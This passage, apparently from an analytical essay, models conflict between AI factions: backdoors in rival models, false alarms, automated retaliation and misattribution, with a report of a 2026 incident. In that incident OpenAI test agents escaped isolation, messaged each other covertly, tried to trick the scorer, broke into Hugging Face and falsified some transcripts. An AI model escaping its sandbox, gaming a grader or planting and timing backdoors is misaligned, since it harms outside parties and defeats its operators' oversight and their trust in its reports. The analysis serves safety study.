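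Detection results deserve similar caution because researchers tested their scanners and probes mostly on small models with simple backdoors, and a rival with the same scanners could keep adjusting its backdoor until they missed it. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that progressed from a dormant implant to widespread destruction, although many of the separate steps had occurred. That is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor still waiting for its trigger could go unnoticed.

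### Use it or lose it

If an AI system did manage to plant a backdoor in a rival, it would have to decide when to use it. As a hypothetical example with invented payoffs, suppose A has a backdoor that would let it disable B. A gets 1 from peace, 0.8 from a successful attack through the backdoor, and −1 if B attacks when A doesn't have the backdoor. If B attacks while A still has the backdoor, A can use it to stop the attack and gets 0.8.

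Let q be the chance that B will attack later, and r the chance that A will have lost the backdoor by then, because B has retrained its model or found the tampering. A should wait as long as

q / (1 − q) < 0.2 / (1.8 × r).

This is Schelling's condition for restraint, except that the loss from failing to attack in time (1.8) counts only if the backdoor is gone.

| Chance that A loses the backdoor before it needs it (r) | A attacks now if it thinks B's chance of attacking later is above |
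|---|---|
| 0% | Never attacks |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

Suppose A has hidden a backdoor in the model of its rival, B. If the backdoor will last, A can wait to see what B does, but if the next retraining will probably remove it, A has a reason to attack before then. Announcing a retraining could therefore provoke an attack, even if B only wants to make its model better at chemistry and doesn't know about the backdoor. B would be safer if it kept its training dates secret, or updated its model so often that no single date mattered.

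The experiments do not give a value for r. Training on clean data only slowly weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and the backdoors in sleeper agents survived several kinds of safety training. If the poisoned documents stay in B's training data, a new model trained from scratch could pick up the same backdoor. Planted access may therefore last longer than access through an ordinary software flaw, which ends when the owner installs a patch.

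The backdoor might also fail. Suppose it works with probability 0.6, and a failed attack is as bad for A as being attacked. Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08. Even if A were certain to lose the backdoor at the next retraining, it would attack only if it put the chance of a later attack by B above 46 percent, compared with 10 percent for a backdoor that always works. Testing the backdoor on B's running system could reveal it, but a stolen copy of B's latest weights would let A test it in private. The more reliable the backdoor proved, the stronger A's reason to use it before losing it.

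### A faction that suspects itself

Even if A has planted nothing, B has to worry that its model has been subverted and might overlook the signs of an attack or refuse to retaliate after one. B could ask the model to look for tampering, but a compromised model might lie or have been trained not to notice. A could not easily reassure B either, because it cannot prove that it never planted a backdoor.

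Whether this suspicion makes B more aggressive depends on what B thinks the backdoor would do. If A has to send a trigger, B's forces will work normally until it arrives. B can strike first before that, but may be unable to retaliate if A strikes first, a combination that is the most likely to cause a war.

In the model of Chassang and Padro i Miquel, a little suspicion of subversion might be enough to end peace. In the earlier example with backups, peace can last because V − F, which is 2, exceeds W − S, which is 1.5. Now suppose each faction thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival could switch off the faction's defences during an attack, which would lower S, the payoff from being struck, from 1.5 to −1. The expected value of S falls to 0.75, and W − S rises to 2.25. Peace can no longer last, even though neither side's gain from striking first has changed.

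If B suspected that the backdoor was already active and would make B's own attacks fail too, striking first would look less attractive, and B might prefer to negotiate or to hide its doubts.

B could keep a second model, trained on different data by a separate process, to watch for attacks and control retaliation. If each model had an independent 30 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 9 percent. The chances would not be independent if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages or learned from the same older model. *Phantom Transfer* shows that one set of poisoned answers can affect models from several developers.

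### Subversion instead of open attack

A faction that could subvert its rival might not need to attack it openly. It could slow the rival's research, read its plans or make its model give up slightly too much compute in negotiations. Such a conflict would destroy much less than a war.

Subversion is also more tempting because it does little damage. If A can take over B's model and keep B's data centres running for its own use, the conflict destroys almost nothing, and by Fearon's condition even a small first-mover advantage is then enough to rule out a deal. Two factions might therefore race to subvert each other even if neither would ever bomb the other.

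Discovering a backdoor could turn a covert conflict into an open one. If B finds a backdoor that A planted, it cannot tell whether A wanted to spy, to insure itself against an attack or to prepare its own. B also has to assume that there may be other backdoors it has not found. It therefore has the same reason to strike early as a faction that only suspects tampering, but with much better evidence.

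B could secretly disable the backdoor it has found and leave it looking intact, so that A would rely on a weapon that no longer worked. If A then attacked, B would be ready. This possibility gives A another reason to doubt a backdoor it cannot test, but the trick protects B only after A has attacked. To prevent the attack, B would have to let A know the backdoor was gone.

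## Decision time and false alarms at machine speed

Suppose that three of a faction's data centres go offline within a minute. The cause could be a power cut, a bad software update or the start of an attack that will soon reach its other sites. The faction has to detect the problem, verify its cause, decide on a response and carry it out. It can respond on good evidence only if

detection + verification + decision + action < attack time,

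where the attack time runs from the attack's first step to the moment the faction can no longer respond. With invented figures, detection might take 1 minute, verification 20, the decision 2 and the action 5, which makes 28 minutes in all. That is quick enough against an attack that takes an hour. If the attack takes 15 minutes, the faction loses its ability to respond while it is still checking.

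A faction in that position can act on weak evidence, authorise software in advance to respond immediately, or wait and rely on whatever survives an attack. Waiting avoids the risk of starting a war by mistaking a power cut for an attack, but it is viable only for a faction that can recover or retaliate afterwards.

### How quickly intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in the 2025 attacks it investigated, criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one case an intruder began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing their speed.

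Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another doing the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The 22 seconds therefore reflect how closely the groups cooperate, not how fast they can disable a victim. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations that year.

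Victims are much slower. In Mandiant's cases, the median intruder was inside for 14 days before anybody noticed, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Some intruders who hid in routers and similar devices, which ordinary security software cannot monitor, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they could not find out how these intruders had got in.

An AI faction that watched its own machines constantly might do better. But a rival preparing a first strike would probably hide for months, as spies do, and act like a criminal gang only in the last few minutes. The faction would have plenty of time to find the intruder but very little to respond once the attack became obvious. Kutscher also says that Mandiant does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI, so attacks that rely more on AI could be faster.

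### Schelling's warning systems

Schelling showed in his 1958 analysis of surprise attack that making an alarm more sensitive can backfire. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more money can reduce both errors. For a given budget, however, a system that misses fewer attacks usually raises more false alarms, and a false alarm may cause its owner to attack.

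Let m be the chance that a side attacks for some reason unrelated to its warning system, such as irrationality, and f the chance that a false alarm makes it attack. Its total chance of attacking when it should not is

1 − (1 − m)(1 − f).

Each side chooses the best setting for its warning system given how dangerous its rival currently is. If the rival becomes more likely to attack, missing an attack becomes the more serious error, so the side accepts more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to the rival, which adjusts its own system in response. In Schelling's basic game, fear either made an attack certain or had no effect, but here it can raise the danger step by step even though both sides calculate their best choices.

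The table gives an invented example in which m is 1 percent for both sides. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack is worth -15 to the victim, and every other kind of war is worth 0, including one that a side starts by mistake.

| Setting on both sides | Attacks it catches | Chance of attacking on a false alarm | Chance that at least one side attacks | Value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
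| Low | 50% | 1% | 4% | 0.81 |
| Medium | 80% | 3% | 8% | 0.81 |
| High | 95% | 10% | 21% | 0.72 |

If both start on the low setting, each does better by switching to medium, because its rival has a 2 percent chance of attacking. Once both have switched, that chance rises to 4 percent, which makes the high setting worthwhile. Both then switch to high, and the chance of war is one in five, although neither has become more hostile.

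If neither side had a warning system, each side's payoff would be 0.83, higher than under any of the three settings. Schelling also found in his own model that both sides do better without warning systems, if they are equally likely to launch a deliberate attack and must have identical systems. But if neither side had a warning system, each would gain by secretly installing one.

The spiral can settle earlier than it does in this example if false alarms rise quickly with sensitivity. Schelling also points out an opposing effect that the example leaves out. As a rival's system becomes more reliable, a mistaken attack is less likely to catch the rival by surprise, so the consequences are worse for the attacker.

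Two factions could agree to make their alarms less sensitive, but they would struggle to verify compliance. How much evidence a side will demand in a crisis depends more on its decision rule than on equipment an inspector could see. In an AI faction, that rule might be a single number in a program, which the faction could change instantly. More factions would make agreement harder, because a faction that turned down its alarms to reassure one rival would also see less of what the others were doing.

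### How often a good detector is wrong

Schelling notes that false alarms are a risk per unit of time, while missed attacks are a risk per attack. A faction that checks its systems constantly will therefore collect false alarms even if each check is extremely accurate. Suppose its detector makes one false alarm per million checks and checks once a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

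1 − 0.999999^86,400 ≈ 8 percent.

Over a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 90 percent, and over a year the faction can expect about 32. At a thousand checks a second, it can expect 86 a day. These figures assume errors are independent. In practice, one fault might set off a burst of alarms that the faction could recognise as a single incident.

Most alarms will be false even if the detector never misses an attack. If a real attack comes once in ten years, the slower detector will raise about 316 alarms in that time, of which one is real, so any given alarm has about a 0.3 percent chance of being real. A second, independent check that rejects 99 percent of false alarms and never rejects a real one would let through about three false alarms in ten years, along with the real one. A confirmed alarm would then have about a 24 percent chance of being real.

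Whether that is enough to justify an attack depends on what the faction could lose. In an earlier example, a faction that would not survive a surprise attack struck whenever it judged the danger to be above 1.1 percent. Such a faction would ignore an unconfirmed alarm but attack on a confirmed one, even though three out of four confirmed alarms are false. It would start a war by mistake about once every three years.

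A second check that rejected 99.9 percent of false alarms would reduce this to about once in 30 years. But the second check has to be independent of the first. If both rely on the same logs, an intruder or a software error that corrupts the logs could make both fail. The second check also takes time, and a faction that expects to be disabled within minutes may not wait for it.

### Deciding in advance

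A faction can save time by deciding in advance what it will do. For governments, this usually means letting a machine act without waiting for a person. An AI faction with no humans to consult could face a similar choice between having a thousand copies of its model examine an incident for an hour and letting a small program react within a millisecond.

Disconnecting a data centre for a few minutes is a sensible automatic response to weak evidence, but launching a counterattack is not. If the program disconnected the centre for ten minutes after each of the 32 false alarms a year, the centre would lose about five hours, or 0.06 percent of its running time. If the program launched a counterattack each time, it would start a war after about 12 days on average.

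Even a harmless response has drawbacks. A rival that learned how to set off the alarm could do so a hundred times a day and keep the data centre offline for nearly 17 hours. The rival might also mistake the disconnection for a last precaution before an attack.

Some counterattacks are safer to automate than others. A faction with ten sites could instruct an offline reserve to retaliate only if at least seven of them had been silent for an hour. This would preserve the threat of retaliation even if an attack disabled the models that normally made such decisions, and the faction would not have to judge an attack before it did any damage. However, a faulty update might silence seven sites at once and trigger retaliation by mistake, and the reserve would be useless if the attack reached it too.

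Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argues that competition could push armed forces to delegate more decisions to machines than they want to. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with him, writes that Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors used machines that made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre fears that such machines could start a "flash war", which he compares to the sudden stock-market crash of 6 May 2010.

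### The flash crash of 2010

The crash began in futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the timeline from the American regulators' joint report. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds the time the selling program stopped.

| Time in New York | What happened |
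|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:45:28 | The price has fallen 5.1 percent, and buy orders have shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilises, and it soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops. |
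| 3:08 | The contracts are nearly back at their earlier price, and so are most shares. |

The fund's program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first but did not want to hold many. Together, they and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts. Trading volume rose to nearly eight times its earlier level during the crash, which raised the program's target, so it could sell faster just as buyers were disappearing.

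Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their software tended to take the last few orders at a given price just before the price moved, so slower traders got a worse price. In the later journal version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. This way of trading did little harm on an ordinary day, but it helped deepen the fall once there were too few buyers.

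Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that AI agents raise the same kind of problem, because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Two factions could each test their own defensive software thoroughly and still not know how the two programs would react to each other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are trying to anticipate such failures, and say many of the threats they describe are not yet widely observed.

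A five-second pause was enough to halt the fall in the futures price. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to set a new price. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 prices.

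Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading after a sudden price move. According to the *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, exchanges began in June 2010 to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved too sharply. These pauses came only after a trade at an extreme price, and mistaken trades sometimes triggered them. From 2013, exchanges instead blocked trades outside a band around the recent average price, and paused trading if the price did not return to the band within 15 seconds.

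The crash had not been broad enough to trigger the existing market-wide breakers, so regulators lowered those thresholds too. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the levels as falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in a day. Either of the first two normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day.

### From a flash crash to a flash war

Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock markets. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he again asked whether fast-moving machines could escalate a conflict in ways that humans would struggle to control. The stock market flash crash is a useful comparison because it involved real money and automated systems, and nobody intended the result. It shows that simple programs can together cause a large failure within minutes.

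It is weaker evidence about war, because all the futures trades passed through one exchange, which could stop them whether or not the traders agreed. Attacks between AI factions would not pass through any shared system, so each faction would have to stop its own. A faction that paused while its opponent did not might lose the war during the pause.

Markets can also recover in ways that wars can't. Low prices attract buyers, and exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades afterwards. In a war, nobody can cancel the damage, and a faction that has lost its data centres looks weaker, which may attract further attacks.

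The causes also differ. The fund's program sold to fill a quota, not to preempt an attack by other programs. Schelling's warning systems are closer to the case of two AI factions, because each side reacts to the danger that the other poses. A flash war might also be easier to foresee than a flash crash, because two factions could study each other's likely reactions for months, while the crash involved thousands of traders who knew little about one another.

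*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus (2023)* casts doubt on the idea of war at machine speed, which it says is always ten years away. Over decades of such predictions, armed forces have come to depend more on information systems, but they have also had more trouble coordinating and have become stuck in long wars. This history is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden, fully automated wars between states. It is less relevant to AI factions, which would not have to pass decisions through a human chain of command, although large groups of AI agents can also have trouble coordinating.

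### When everything gets faster

Whether speed makes a mistaken war more likely depends on how long an attack takes compared with the response to it, because AI systems could verify, communicate and negotiate faster as well as attack faster. If AI made every step a hundred times faster, the 28-minute response described earlier would take 17 seconds and the 15-minute attack would take 9. The faction would be no better or worse off. If only verification and the decision became a hundred times faster, the response would take just over 6 minutes, and the faction could act on good evidence with time to spare.

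Physical attacks are the most hopeful case. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, regardless of how intelligent the attacker is. If a faction analysed evidence a hundred times faster than a human staff, it could do the equivalent of 50 hours of staff work before the missile landed. It would have no reason to react within a second, because it would lose nothing by waiting until the last moment at which it could still respond.

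Digital attacks are more worrying because they can speed up along with the defence, while parts of verification stay slow. For example, an electrician may have to travel to a substation to find out why the power failed, and faster software will not shorten that trip. Finding out who was behind an attack may take even longer.

Factions could ask each other about a suspicious event and get an answer almost at once. A simple denial would be weak evidence, since an attacker would also deny attacking. Logs that explained the event would be stronger evidence, if the faction that asked could check them before the suspected attack would be complete.

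Software can shut down a data centre in seconds, but the owner may be able to restart it within hours or days unless the attack damages equipment. An attacker that wanted a lasting victory might therefore have to follow up with a physical attack, which would give the victim time to recover or retaliate. If the digital attack did destroy equipment, slow repairs would prolong the loss and increase the fear of being struck.

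Secure backups make waiting less risky because they reduce what a faction loses by failing to attack in time. The faction with a limit of 1.1 percent stood to lose 9 this way, compared with 0.1 by attacking needlessly. If backups and spare chips cut the 9 to 1, it would hold back until the danger exceeded 9 percent. If they cut it to 0.3, the limit would rise to 25 percent, and the faction could wait even after a confirmed alarm, which is real about 24 percent of the time.

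Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now try to delete backups and take over the software that manages many machines at once, so that victims cannot recover without paying. He recommends keeping backups outside the main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. A faction would also need to practise restoring them. If a rival had secretly deleted or infected its backups, the faction might wait out an attack, wrongly believing it could recover.

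## Misattribution and wars started by a third party

A faction with good enough backups can wait out an attack, but it still has to find out who attacked. Investigators usually start with the logs on the victim's machines, follow the attacker's commands back through the servers that relayed them, and compare its software with what they know from earlier attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) adds other clues, including the choice of target and the language and style of the malicious code. All these clues can mislead investigators, who can make three kinds of mistake.

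| Mistake | What the victim does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | Sees an attack that nobody made | In 2018 America's Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Its own Michigan branch had hired hackers to simulate one. |
| **Detection failure** | Misses a real attack | While Stuxnet was damaging its centrifuges, Iran blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage. |
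| **Misidentification** | Blames the wrong attacker | In 1998 the American defence department blamed Iraq for break-ins by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. |

The 1998 mistake was dangerous because the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The break-ins seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the Americans sent a strike team there before they identified the teenagers. Some attackers cause such mistakes on purpose. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses to turn suspicion on North Korea.

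Attackers would be easier to misidentify if they were AI factions. Knowing which model carried out an attack would not identify the faction, because a company's customers all run copies of the same model, and anyone who had stolen its weights could do so too. A capable model could also imitate another's tools and coding habits. Some of a faction's agents might attack without the rest knowing, so the faction could sincerely deny an attack that its own agents had carried out.

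### One attack and three suspects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that faction D suffers an attack that carries A's signature, meaning the tools and habits that D associates with A. D already suspected A most. C is good at framing A and leaves A's signature in half of its attacks, while B would leave it only by coincidence. To update its suspicions, D takes the probability it had assigned to each faction's guilt and multiplies it by the chance of seeing the signature if that faction was guilty. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.605.

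| Suspect | Suspicion before | Chance of A's signature if guilty | Product | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 89% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 8% |

The signature mostly rules out B but barely changes D's suspicion of C, which falls from 10 percent to 8 percent. If all three suspects ran copies of the same model and left the same signature 90 percent of the time, the signature would not help D distinguish between them, and D's suspicions would stay at 60, 30 and 10 percent.

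Framing works best against a faction that the victim already distrusts. If D had initially assigned a probability of 0.3 to A and 0.6 to B, the same signature would have left a 23 percent chance that A was innocent, compared with 11 percent here.

Whether 89 percent is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. In the rule that Baliga and colleagues use, D retaliates if

benefit of retaliating > chance that A is innocent × cost of hitting an innocent faction.

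The benefit of retaliating might come from disrupting the attack or discouraging the next one. If the benefit is 1, D should retaliate if the loss from a mistake would be less than about 9.3. If hitting A by mistake would start a war in which D lost 50, the expected loss would be 5.4, and D should hold back. But if D thought A's next attack would destroy it, the benefit might be 100, and D would retaliate unless the loss from a mistake was more than about 930.

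### How a third party could start a war

C might frame A just to escape punishment, but it might also want A and D to fight. A conflict that a third party provokes between two others is called a catalytic conflict. Arthur Lee Burns examined the idea in *The Rationale of Catalytic War* (1959), which Schelling cites. At the time, people worried that a smaller country might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear war.

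The provoker picks two factions that already fear each other, attacks one and leaves traces that point to the other. The victim blames the wrong faction and retaliates. The accused faction has done nothing, so it sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and responds in kind. The provoker stays out of the war and gains from the damage.

This plan can fail at every step. Suppose C's attack succeeds with probability 0.7, D then blames A with probability 0.6, D retaliates before it learns the truth with probability 0.5, and the exchange grows into a war with probability 0.5. The chance of a war is then

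0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 10 percent.

If D exposes C in another 10 percent of attempts, the plan is worthwhile for C only if it would gain at least about as much from the war as it would lose from exposure. If C keeps trying until it either causes a war or gets caught, the two outcomes are about equally likely.

C also has to be better off after the war. A long fight that exhausted both A and D might suit it. But if D won within hours and took over A's data centres, C would face a stronger rival. C would also lose if the fighting destroyed the factories that make everyone's chips.

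The forgery can start a war without fully convincing D. If A sees the forged signature, it knows that D will probably blame it. In Schelling's basic game, if a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side holds back only while it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50 percent. So if A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that D will retaliate, A attacks first, even though it knows it is innocent.

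More factions mean more possible provokers. Three factions offer three combinations of a provoker and two rivals, and ten factions offer 360. But a victim with many suspects also has more reason to doubt that the most obvious suspect is guilty.

### When one suspect gives cover to others

In the model that Baliga and colleagues built to study deterrence, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. Each knows how much it would gain, but the defender does not. The defender sees a signal, which may point to one of them or may look like business as usual, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. Measured against the cost of suffering retaliation, an attacker goes ahead if

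gain > chance of retaliation if it attacks − chance of retaliation if nobody attacks.

The last term accounts for false alarms, which can bring retaliation on a faction that has done nothing. Suppose D would retaliate against C with probability 0.5 if C attacked, and with probability 0.1 if nobody did. Attacking then adds only 0.4 to C's risk of retaliation. Without false alarms it would add 0.5, so C would need a larger gain to make an attack worthwhile.

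When one faction becomes more aggressive, the others are less likely to be blamed for their own attacks. In the example with three suspects, suppose A became twice as likely to attack and the others did not change. After seeing A's signature, D would be 94 percent sure that A was guilty and would put the chance that it was C at 4 percent, about half as much as before. C would have less retaliation to fear and would attack more often. MIT News quotes Wolitzky as saying that if America's first instinct after every cyberattack is to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

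This effect is limited because suspicion depends on how likely each faction is to attack compared with the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would face at least as much suspicion and retaliation as before. The model therefore has a single equilibrium, unlike many models of crime waves, in which the same conditions can produce either a little crime or a lot.

Better detection can weaken deterrence if it catches more attacks without showing who made them. Suppose factions A and C are equally likely to attack, and D retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure who did it. D's sensors catch 80 percent of A's attacks and 20 percent of C's, but cannot tell them apart. After an alarm, A is guilty with probability 0.8, so D retaliates against A. D then installs new sensors that catch 80 percent of each faction's attacks. D now detects more attacks, but after an alarm each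 faction is guilty with probability 0.5, so D does not retaliate against either.

Insisting on more certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose D keeps the old sensors but adds a test that proves A's guilt in half of A's detected attacks. When the test proves nothing, the chance that A is guilty falls to 67 percent, too low for D to act. D now retaliates for 40 percent of A's attacks instead of 80 percent, but it also no longer punishes A for what C did. That may be a good trade for preventing a catalytic war, because the provoker relies on D hitting the wrong faction.

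Other improvements help deterrence in the model, such as detecting more attacks without affecting how easily D can identify the attacker, and raising fewer false alarms. Deterrence also improves if D fails to notice some attacks that it would otherwise blame on the wrong faction.

Baliga and colleagues also find that attackers are more likely to imitate a faction that is aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A faction would therefore be easier to frame if it used only recognisable weapons so that its rivals could hold it responsible.

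An earlier policy essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), recommends retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not. The 2020 model supports committing to such a policy in advance. An AI faction might do this better than a government by writing the rule into software that its rivals can inspect. But a provoker that read the rule would also learn how much evidence it had to forge.

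*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender that cannot reliably identify attackers can sometimes still deter them by signalling its ability to retaliate.

The model of Baliga and colleagues leaves out two things that would matter between AI factions. First, an innocent faction that suffers retaliation does not hit back in the model, so a mistake does a fixed amount of harm and cannot start a war. Second, no attacker in the model cares whether another potential attacker suffers retaliation. A faction that wanted a rival punished would have a reason to attack beyond the cover the rival provides as another suspect, so the model probably understates the danger from a faction that stands to gain from a war between others.

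### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored the test. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

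| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents get from the test environment to the public internet. |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it. |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its agents, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
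| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face knew a great deal about the attack on it but not who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. The company could not tell which model the attacker had used. Identifying the model might not have identified the attacker, since one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's customers had access to a version of it with more safeguards.

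Many of the traces led to innocent people. The agents used login credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users, stored files in a stranger's account on another service, and worked from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that the agents were trying to frame these people, but an investigator who relied only on those traces would have accused the wrong party.

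OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious scanning to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They repaired the damage, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Different parts of OpenAI therefore knew different things, and the same could happen in an AI faction with thousands of copies.

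OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Its own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an AI agent framework.

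Identifying the attacker did not establish its motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later analysis, which inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, however, could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face, but a faction that found a rival's agents in its systems would need to know whether they were cheating on a test or preparing for war.

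The agents in this incident were trying to pass a test, not fighting a war between AI factions. They mostly cooperated, although some of their projects ended in conflicts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, mentions one agent that judged another's actions malicious and refused to take part. Nobody was trying to set OpenAI and Hugging Face against each other, and Hugging Face could turn to law enforcement. The case is good evidence that agents can attack an outsider without their operator knowing, and that the victim may be unable to identify them without help. It provides little evidence about whether an AI faction would try to start a war between two others.

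METR's findings also have gaps. Its data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and it relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the rest. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but that nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. Neither period includes the days in which OpenAI identified its own agents, so the account of that discovery comes mainly from OpenAI.

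Other agents have escaped from tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic disclosed similar cases and that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It is therefore not rare for operators to lose track of their agents, even if few cases have gone as far as this one.

### Waiting, comparing records and asking the accused

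OpenAI and Hugging Face could tolerate a week of uncertainty because neither feared destruction. A faction that might lose its ability to respond within minutes would have much less time. If D can wait, though, waiting is useful whether or not it finds anything. Suppose that if C framed A, D has a 20 percent chance each day of discovering it. D would then have a 79 percent chance of discovering the framing within a week. If D found nothing in that time, the probability that A was guilty would rise from 89 to 95 percent, giving D better grounds for retaliating.

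C could use the delay to stage a second attack with the same signature. If D treated the second attack as independent evidence, it would become 95 percent sure that A was guilty. But a faction that has forged a signature once can probably do it again. If C's second forgery was certain to succeed, D should be only 91 percent sure, so it would have underestimated the chance of A's innocence by almost half.

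Comparing records worked in July because each company held part of the evidence, but factions would have reason to doubt each other's records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, so D should give little weight to logs that A's own agents could have altered. Sharing logs also exposes secrets. Hugging Face was glad that its analysis had kept the stolen credentials on its own machines, and a faction at risk of war would have more to hide. Rivals could reduce that risk of exposure by agreeing before a crisis which records to share and who may read them.

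D could also ask A for logs of what its agents were doing, since a bare denial would prove little. Suppose an innocent A could produce convincing logs with probability 0.8, and a guilty A could forge them with probability 0.1. If A produces such logs, the chance that it is guilty falls from 89 to 51 percent, and if it can't, the chance rises to 97 percent. With the logs, D would retaliate only if the harm from a mistake were less than about twice the benefit, compared with 9.3 times before. If the chance of forgery were only 1 percent, the logs would lower the chance that A is guilty to 9 percent and make C the main suspect, at 70 percent.

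That last inference would be unfair to a faction that did not know what its own agents had done. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, OpenAI could honestly have said that it had no reason to think so. D would do better to ask A to search its systems, and to give it a few days to report back.

A might then admit that some of its agents had attacked without permission. But A could make the same excuse if it had ordered the attack, so D would want A to give up something valuable to show that it was telling the truth. A would lose little by shutting down the copies responsible, because it could start new ones from the same weights. OpenAI went further and stopped all use of the research model that had led the attack, along with training on models derived from it. A faction built on a single model could not do the same without shutting itself down.

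## Hiding capabilities and the dark forest argument

A faction that expects others to blame it for attacks it did not make, and to disbelieve its denials, might prefer that they knew nothing about it. In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin compares the universe to a forest at night, where every civilisation is an armed hunter who is afraid to make a sound. His argument has four premises:

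1. A civilisation's first need is to survive.
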